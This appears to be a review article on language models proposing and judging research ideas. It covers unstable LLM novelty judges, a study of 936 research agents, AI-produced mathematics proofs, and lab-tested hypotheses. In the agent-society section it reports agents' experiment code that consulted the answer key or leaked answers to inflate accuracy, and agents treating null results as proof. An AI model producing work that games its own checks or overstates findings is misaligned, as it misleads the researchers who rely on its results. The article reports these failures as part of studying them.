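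Lei and colleagues found the same reversal in a tournament scored with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a win against a stronger opponent counts for more. When DeepSeek-V3 judged, MotivGraph-SoIQ was rated 1064 and the published papers 1001, so on the usual Elo scale the system would win about 59% of comparisons. When people judged, the ratings were 1029 and 1066, so the papers would win about 55%. DeepSeek-V3 had also written the system's ideas and may have favoured its own style.

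The system's measured improvement over its rivals also depends on the judge. The LLM judge scored it 0.78 points above the best rival on novelty, and human judges scored it 0.05 points above.

### Ideas with a known verdict

Checking a judge against two human averages is a limited test. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on hundreds of ideas that reviewers had already judged. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI.

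The novelty labels came from the written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviewers do not score novelty separately, so Opus 4.6 searched their comments for explicit statements about it. For example, one reviewer dismissed a paper on detecting objects in 3D as "procedural integration of existing components". A PhD student checked 50 of these statements and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

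A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. Papers counted as less novel if they met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. A model removed the experimental results from the abstracts so that the judges saw something closer to an untested idea.

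Judges in idea-generating systems have to assess machine-written ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues made a second set of pairs, each matching a highly rated human idea with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and wrote each idea in a single attempt. The researchers assumed that the machine-written idea in each pair was less novel than the human one.

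This assumption could be wrong in some cases, so a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of either idea. In 25 of them, the strongest judge had chosen the machine's idea or failed to choose. The professor picked the human idea every time. One of the rejected proposals, "Spectrum Learning", would combine several standard ways of training a model and learn how much weight to give each. The professor called it a "generic and vague combination of standard things".

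One expert is a small sample. The human labels also have a weakness, because the novel papers had much higher overall ratings than the less novel ones. A judge could therefore do well by recognizing good papers without knowing which were new. This should have made the task easier, but with the standard instructions the judges still picked the more novel of two human ideas only 74 to 84% of the time, counting ties as failures.

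### One sentence in the prompt

The judges' answers depended heavily on how Sternlicht and colleagues asked the question. Their standard prompt defines novelty and warns against giving credit for trivial combinations. Two shorter prompts contain no definition. One tells the judge that conference reviewers found one idea novel and the other not, and asks which they found novel. The other leaves out the reviewers and just asks which idea is novel. The table shows accuracy on pairs of one human and one machine-written idea, with ties counting as half right:

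| Judge | Standard prompt | Which did reviewers find novel? | Which is novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly always right with one of the short prompts and slightly worse than guessing with the other, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, regardless of the labels. GPT-5.2 changed much less.

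Mentioning reviewers may help for a reason that has little to do with novelty. When the prompt mentions a top conference, the judge might simply pick the idea that looks more like a real submission, which in the mixed pairs is always the human one. When both ideas came from real submissions, adding the sentence about reviewers to the short prompt raised accuracy by only 1 to 11 points, compared with 6 to 49 points on the mixed pairs (counting ties as half right). The smaller gain fits this explanation, but the sentence still has some effect when neither idea is machine-written. Sternlicht and colleagues tested for an effect of writing style by putting all the ideas into a common format, and the prompts still changed the results in the same direction. But a shared format would not hide differences in how specific or realistic the ideas are.

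A judge that looks stable on human papers can also be unstable on machine-written ideas. When both ideas were human-written and ties counted as failures, switching between the short prompts changed Opus 4.6's score by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7. A developer who tested both judges on published papers would probably choose GPT-5.4, but it did far worse than Opus 4.6 on machine-written ideas when the prompt just asked which idea was novel.

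The same problem affects comparisons between idea-generating systems. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas by Opus 4.5 with ideas by the weaker Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus won 38.3% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the prompt that mentions reviewers. Ties did not count as wins, so part of this shift may come from fewer ties. Still, a researcher could make the stronger model look much more original by changing the prompt. When the GPT judges compared two GPT models, the results shifted by at most 7.1 points.

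### Why searching and longer reasoning help so little

An obvious remedy is to let the judges see earlier work. Sternlicht and colleagues searched for papers related to each idea's main contributions and gave the judges five abstracts per idea. This helped some judges by up to 16 points but made no clear difference to others.

They examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 was right in all three attempts without the abstracts and wrong in all three with them. Some of the novel ideas combined known components in a new way. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 identified the components as known but still gave credit for the combination. With the abstracts, it matched each component to a different paper and labeled the whole idea a simple synthesis.

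GPT-5.4 made the opposite error with some machine-written ideas. Using only its own knowledge, it had correctly dismissed them as familiar, but after reading five abstracts that did not fully cover an idea, it concluded that the idea was new. It was asked to judge novelty in relation to the papers provided, which probably encouraged this. A judge given a few papers can therefore do worse than one given none, because it stops using what it already knows.

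A much stronger search did not solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, search the web for as long as it wanted before deciding whether a single idea was novel. They measured performance with a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of "novel" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of novel ideas the judge finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

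They calculated F1 separately for the novel and the not-novel ideas and averaged the two scores to get macro-F1, which is 100 for a perfect judge. On the set with machine-written ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the standard search, and cost ten times as much.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects. When Sternlicht and colleagues reduced reasoning effort from high to low, Opus 4.6's score on single human ideas fell from 80.5 to 73.9, but GPT-5.4's rose from 66.6 to 72.6. Extra reasoning can help a judge apply a standard it already has, but it may also lead the judge to abandon a correct first impression.

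Programs built specifically to check novelty did no better. One, from the second version of The AI Scientist, searches for papers repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. Using Opus 4.6, it scored 65.2 on the set of human ideas and cost $77.91 to run. The same model with a plain prompt, low effort and no search scored 73.9 and cost $2.43. These results make it less surprising that an automatic check in the 2024 study discarded only about 1% of proposals.

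### Good reasons, cautious scores

The judges in these tests had to say yes or no, or choose between two ideas. Many systems instead ask for a score on a scale, which creates another problem. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) studied this problem with RINoBench, a set of 1,381 machine learning ideas. Each idea comes with related papers, a human novelty score from 1 to 5 and an expert's written reasons for the score.

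Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave most ideas a 3 or a 4 out of 5. Except for Gemini 3 Pro, which occasionally used the ends of the scale, none of them correctly identified any idea that people had rated 1 or 5. Bao and colleagues similarly found that models tended not to give weak hypotheses low scores.

The average error was only 0.8 to 1.0 points, but a small error doesn't show that a model can find the best and worst ideas. A judge that always answers 3 can't find them, yet it is never wrong by more than two points. Such a judge does badly on macro-F1, which here averages F1 over all five scores. The best model reached 17.1 out of 100, while picking one of the five scores at random would get up to about 20, depending on how common each score is.

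The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. They included 65 to 80% of the experts' points about what was already known, and 61 to 70% of the points about what was new. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models can identify more about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect. This failure differs from the confirmation bias Lei and colleagues describe, because the models were judging other people's ideas and identified the relevant facts, but did not turn them into a clear verdict.

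The remedy takes the verdict from inside the model instead of from its answer:

1. The model reads the idea, the related papers and a description in words of each level of novelty. It reasons about them without seeing or writing any numbers.
2. When the reasoning ends, a program copies the model's internal activity at the last token, a long list of numbers h.
3. A small classifier converts h into one of the five levels.
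4. The program adds the description of that level to the model's text, and the model continues from there with a written justification.

The classifier uses logistic regression. In its usual form, this method has a list of weights w and a constant b for each level. It multiplies each number in h by its weight, sums the results and adds the constant, which gives the level a score s = w · h + b. The probability of a level is e^s for that level divided by the sum of e^s over all five levels. Schopf and colleagues train only the weights and constants, using the human scores, and leave the language model unchanged.

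The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so the researchers tested it on nine open models. Macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, on average 22.3% better than the best alternative for each model. The ratings given to ideas were also spread more evenly across the scale, although the three Qwen3 models still never correctly identified an idea rated 1. Model size made little difference, with Gemma 3 scoring 24.4 with 4 billion parameters (internal numbers set in training) and Llama 3.1 scoring 20.6 with 70 billion.

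This is a real improvement, but a macro-F1 of 25 is still poor. It is also unclear whether the classifier detects a belief the model has formed by reasoning. Schopf and colleagues repeated the test at different points in the text and report that the signal builds up during reasoning. However, their results, averaged over the nine models, are 20.0 at the first token of reasoning, about 19 a quarter of the way through and at the halfway point, and 22.3 at the end. Most of what the classifier uses is therefore available before the model has reasoned. Part of the gain may come from learning how often human reviewers give each score, although training the models further on the same scores helped less.

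### What happens when a weak judge chooses

The more candidates a system generates, the more the result depends on the judge that chooses among them. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the true quality of ideas and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is r. If the system keeps the top-scoring idea out of N, its expected quality is

r × m

where m is how far the best of N random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 100 ideas, m is about 2.5, and for 1,000 it is about 3.2.

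A perfect judge (r = 1) choosing from 100 ideas would therefore pick one 2.5 standard deviations above the average. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, the correlation between the judges' and the scientists' ratings was at most 0.35. A judge with that correlation would pick an idea only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. Generating ten times as many ideas would raise this to about 1.1, so improving the judge would help far more than generating more ideas.

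Even a weak judge can be useful, because an idea 0.9 standard deviations above the average is still clearly better than a random one. But taking the judge's score at face value is risky. The judge rates its top choice 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so most of the apparent advantage is error. A correlation with a single scientist's rating probably understates how well a judge tracks real quality, because scientists disagree too, but any imperfect judge overestimates its top choice in the same way.

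This model treats the judge's errors as random. Errors that always favour the same kind of idea are worse, because they also change what the system produces. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the warnings against trivial novelty from their standard prompt, all six judges became less accurate on pairs that included a machine-written idea, by 5 to 13 points with ties counted as half right, but accuracy changed little on pairs of human ideas. A system whose judge lacks such a warning will probably promote the loose combinations that models already overproduce. If the system then revises the winners and ranks them again, it applies the same preference in each round.

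Researchers may not notice this if they evaluate the finished ideas with a similar judge, because the system's choices will score well when both judges share the same errors. This may have happened when an LLM judge placed MotivGraph-SoIQ above published papers. Sternlicht and colleagues recommend treating automatic novelty scores with caution until evaluations account for this instability. At a minimum, a developer can ask the judge the same question in several ways and have people check a sample of machine-written ideas. That sample should include rejected ideas, since otherwise no one will see the good ideas that the judge wrongly discards.

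## Reports from systems and scientists at work

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers designed as tests. Case reports describe what happened when scientists used these systems for their own work, or when companies tried them on open problems. One well-documented success proves that something is possible, but it doesn't show how often the same system fails, because people rarely write up failed attempts. It can also hide how much people contributed by choosing the problem, discarding weak suggestions and repairing the rest.

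### What scientists ask ChatGPT for

Usage records are less selective than success stories because they include requests that led to nothing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Shan works at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Chatterji is at both OpenAI and Duke University; and Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid OpenAI contractor.

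Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but many scientists also used ChatGPT to develop ideas. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, 68% of them sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. Those messages fell into these groups:

| What the scientist wanted | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
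| Improvements to an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Suggestions for research questions | 23% |
| Unclear | 6% |

Scientists brought their own question or idea about three times as often as they asked for one. They often asked ChatGPT what to investigate while they were still exploring directions. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

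This division of labour suits what models seem to do well. In the comparisons with published papers, models' ideas varied least in the reason for doing a study, and most of these scientists chose that reason themselves. They may have learned that the models' questions were weak, or they may prefer to choose their own. It isn't clear from the messages which explanation is right.

An automatic tool sorted the messages. Nobody read them, to protect the scientists' privacy, so nobody could check the sorting by hand. The participants had also signed up for a free research plan, which probably attracts people who already like using AI. Most importantly, the messages don't show what happened to the ideas. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports Liao's own view that it is still an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

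The team also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that developing ideas would take them about twice as long without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates, because people are bad at judging their own productivity. Of the reasons the scientists gave for expecting AI to speed up discovery, 52% concerned finishing tasks faster and only 23% finding more promising questions. The difficulty they mentioned most often, named by 45%, was the time it takes to check and correct the output.

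### A society of 936 agents

When scientists supply the question and check the answers, their help can hide a model's weaknesses. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, removed much of that help. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 35 human laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The laboratories' staff provided hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers. The agents, about two thirds of them based on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of their experiments trained or tested small open-weight language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

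Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. The table shows how far the agents' average score was above or below the human one on a 10-point scale:

| Criterion | Agents' lead |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
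| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters also saw only text, which is a good reason to distrust their ratings. The study tested 21 setups in which a model judged papers from their text alone, and all 21 failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

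In a second comparison, which didn't use quality scores, Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers from major conferences. The 125 studies were on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without it forgetting old ones), which was the agents' largest topic. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method was proposed in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built, and offered no solution.

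This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conference reviewers select for new methods that work, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. The gap in novelty was small between the agents' studies and preprints, which had passed no such filter. But a filter would have to be very strong to turn 20% into 90%. The agents' habits may also have contributed, since in controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports the main conclusion that the agents' research is rigorous but still needs human guidance.

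### When the agents found their own mistakes

The same study also provides some evidence against the claim that models defend their own ideas. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before they published the study, making 32 corrections in all. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, a lower share than one would expect from agents determined to confirm their own proposals.

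Running code seems to account for much of the difference. One laboratory set up a journal in which agents refereed submissions from the text alone. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly mentioned the limitation.

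When the laboratory ran out of credit, the referees stopped working, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent examined its own submission, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

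A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees could therefore tell serious faults from small ones to some extent, but about half of their major criticisms did not change the conclusion. An agent that had to respond to every criticism would waste much of its effort, which may partly explain why the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests handled their reviews so badly.

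The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect, although a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real one. Agents also plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A survey of similar systems, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites a study of more than 25,000 runs in which about half of the reasoning examined contained untested claims.

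An untested research idea has no code to run, so a critic has only the text. The agents' success at finding faults in finished experiments therefore may not carry over to proposals.

### Old problems, new proofs

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against pessimism about language models' research ability. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the results form 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems.

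The results include advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. One advance concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that the same result from a person "would be an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

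*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, average computing use was equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most of these proofs therefore did not depend on a second model acting as a mentor, though the agent may have criticized its own attempts at length while it worked.

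Anthropic followed on 2 December with a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. An operator moves each point of a space to another point. When a globe turns, for example, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero point and the whole space. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has only the trivial ones. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

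### Why a proof is an easier place to have ideas

In all these cases, people had posed the problem. Mathematicians had already decided that the question was precise, unanswered and worth answering, which is much of what a research idea requires. These results are weak evidence about whether the model could have come up with a question like the invariant subspace problem, or recognized its importance.

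Mathematicians can also check a proof without a laboratory. OpenAI released many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Confident wording and fashionable topics don't affect this check, and a false step is rejected however plausible it looks. Under the simple model of selection described earlier, a system with a nearly perfect judge gains almost the full benefit of generating more candidates. A developer can give a model 4,000 problems and keep the few hundred successes, whereas someone with 4,000 research proposals has to find the good ones using a judge that is often wrong.

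Both bottlenecks matter less under these conditions. A model can start from a false assumption or persist with a hopeless approach, but the resulting proof will fail the check. Models could therefore still have both weaknesses despite the mathematics results. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, the models also had a precise target, but each attempt needed a training run, and the scores varied by chance.

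The proofs still contain real ideas. Settling an old question requires finding the right construction, intermediate claim or connection to another field, and the problem statement rarely offers much of a hint. Claude had to invent an operator with an unusual property that specialists had failed to find for decades. Even if every tool in such a proof came from earlier papers, the combination would not be shallow, because each part has to support the next exactly. When Wang and Luan's system borrowed 1/p + 1/q = 1 from an unrelated paper, the resulting idea did not have to meet that requirement.

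These results show that language models can do more than repeat or loosely recombine what they have read. But models may still often produce loose combinations when nothing forces the parts to fit together. If so, the quality of their ideas depends heavily on how quickly and strictly those ideas can be tested.

Even formal checking has gaps, because Lean verifies the statement that someone entered, which may differ slightly from the theorem in the paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes such a mismatch in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. OpenAI also withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in October 2026.

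A correct proof may not help anyone understand the problem either. In the GRH Polymath project, named after a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from a computer-verified proof that nobody yet understands. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners have signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. This matters in practice to someone looking for research ideas, because mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can reuse elsewhere.

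### Whose idea was it?

It is hard to tell where the ideas behind OpenAI's results came from, because outsiders can't examine the model and OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten of those results. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarizes a report in the journal *Science* about an earlier case. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether extensive work that he and Levent Alpöge had done in OpenAI's Codex could have contributed. OpenAI investigated and said that their recent activity could not have contributed.

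A similar dispute arose over a biological finding. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. A month later, the new system's function was still unknown. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude.

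Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

If Anthropic is right, the Copenhagen conversations can't have reached the agents by either route. The two groups could still have made the same discovery independently, since searches for unusual enzymes in similar data may well find the same ones. The overlap would then even be mildly encouraging, because the agents found something that specialists also thought worth studying.

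Anthropic's statements about training and privacy don't address how much humans guided the agents. If the agents were told to look for anything unusual, nearly all of the idea was theirs, but if they were told to look for CRISPR-like systems with particular features, much of it came from the instruction. A complete record of the instructions, including those for searches that found nothing, would help settle this. Until one is available, the case is good evidence that agents can search enormous databases and recognize something unusual, but weak evidence that they can decide what is worth looking for.

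### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is better documented, with a clearer split between the system's work and people's work. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, describes it as a group of agents, all based on the Gemini model, that propose, criticize, compare and revise hypotheses. They can search the web and specialist databases, including ones on proteins and drug-like compounds. Researchers set the goal and decide which proposals to test.

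In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, researchers asked for existing medicines and other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They tested selected candidates on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells, which helps show whether a compound affects the cancer in particular. One candidate, KIRA6, was most active against the leukaemia line KG-1a and less active against two other lines, MOLM-13 and HL-60.

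An earlier study from 2025 concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage. Researchers tested 25 drugs on organoids, small three-dimensional cell cultures that reproduce some features of a human liver. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that affect how cells regulate their genes, and two of them significantly reduced the signs of fibrosis.

These results show that the system's hypotheses can be specific enough to test and can hold up in a first experiment. Most proposals in the earlier ratings studies did not get that far. But two successes among three drugs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99%. An effect on cells in a dish is also an early result, and the compound must still be shown to be safe and effective in people.

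Grounding is also easier in drug repurposing because the system connects a known compound to a known disease, and databases already record a great deal about both. People chose the disease and decided which suggestions to test. As in mathematics, the question was well defined and had a definite test, although this test was slower and less conclusive.

Robin, a system described in another *Nature* paper from May 2026, also uses experimental results to choose the next step. Researchers applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. The work went through several rounds:

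1. Robin proposed helping certain cells in the retina take up and break down debris.
2. Researchers ran the first experiments.
3. Robin recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that inhibits enzymes involved in this process.
4. The measurements showed more activity in *ABCA1*, a gene whose protein moves fats out of cells.
5. Robin identified two more candidates, ripasudil and KL001, and researchers later found the same increase in *ABCA1* in cells treated with ripasudil.

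The change in *ABCA1* gave the researchers a clue to follow up about how the treatment might work. Li and Chen found that research agents rarely keep the evidence and reasoning behind a change of idea, but in this case the connection between each result and the next experiment is at least visible.

Other systems leave more to the agents. Auto-PSYCH, described in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), proposes theories of human behaviour and tests them on real participants. Its critic simulates data from the best current theory, calculates statistics on those data, and compares them with the same statistics for people. Its objections therefore rest on evidence and not just on reading the theory, like those of the agents that found mistakes by running code. In three classic areas of cognitive psychology, the system found theories that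 predicted behaviour better than leading published ones.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a system for a physics laboratory in which several agents propose research questions and another, acting as head of the laboratory, evaluates their novelty, logic, significance and feasibility. Agents can reject one another's work or send it back, and a safety agent has to approve each experiment. The agents took one investigation from the choice of question to the experimental result, but it concerned how to calibrate the equipment, and they worked within fixed boundaries. This shows that agents can choose a feasible question in a narrow setting, which is far from choosing a laboratory's research direction.

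### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Laboratories may not be short of ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI is changing scientific work, using a survey of scientists, records of conversations with Gemini and a list of specialized AI models. Google and Google DeepMind led the research with a group at MIT. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 41% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The scientists were recruited through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

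Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Codreanu says the burden varies widely between fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist testing a prediction about a protein has to make the protein and try it in a living system. Automated laboratories can't yet remove this difference. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, says they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiment, and work with animals is much harder to automate.

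A laboratory with a growing backlog gains little from more hypotheses of average quality and would gain more from a reliable way to decide which to test first. LLM judges are still bad at the kind of judgement this requires.
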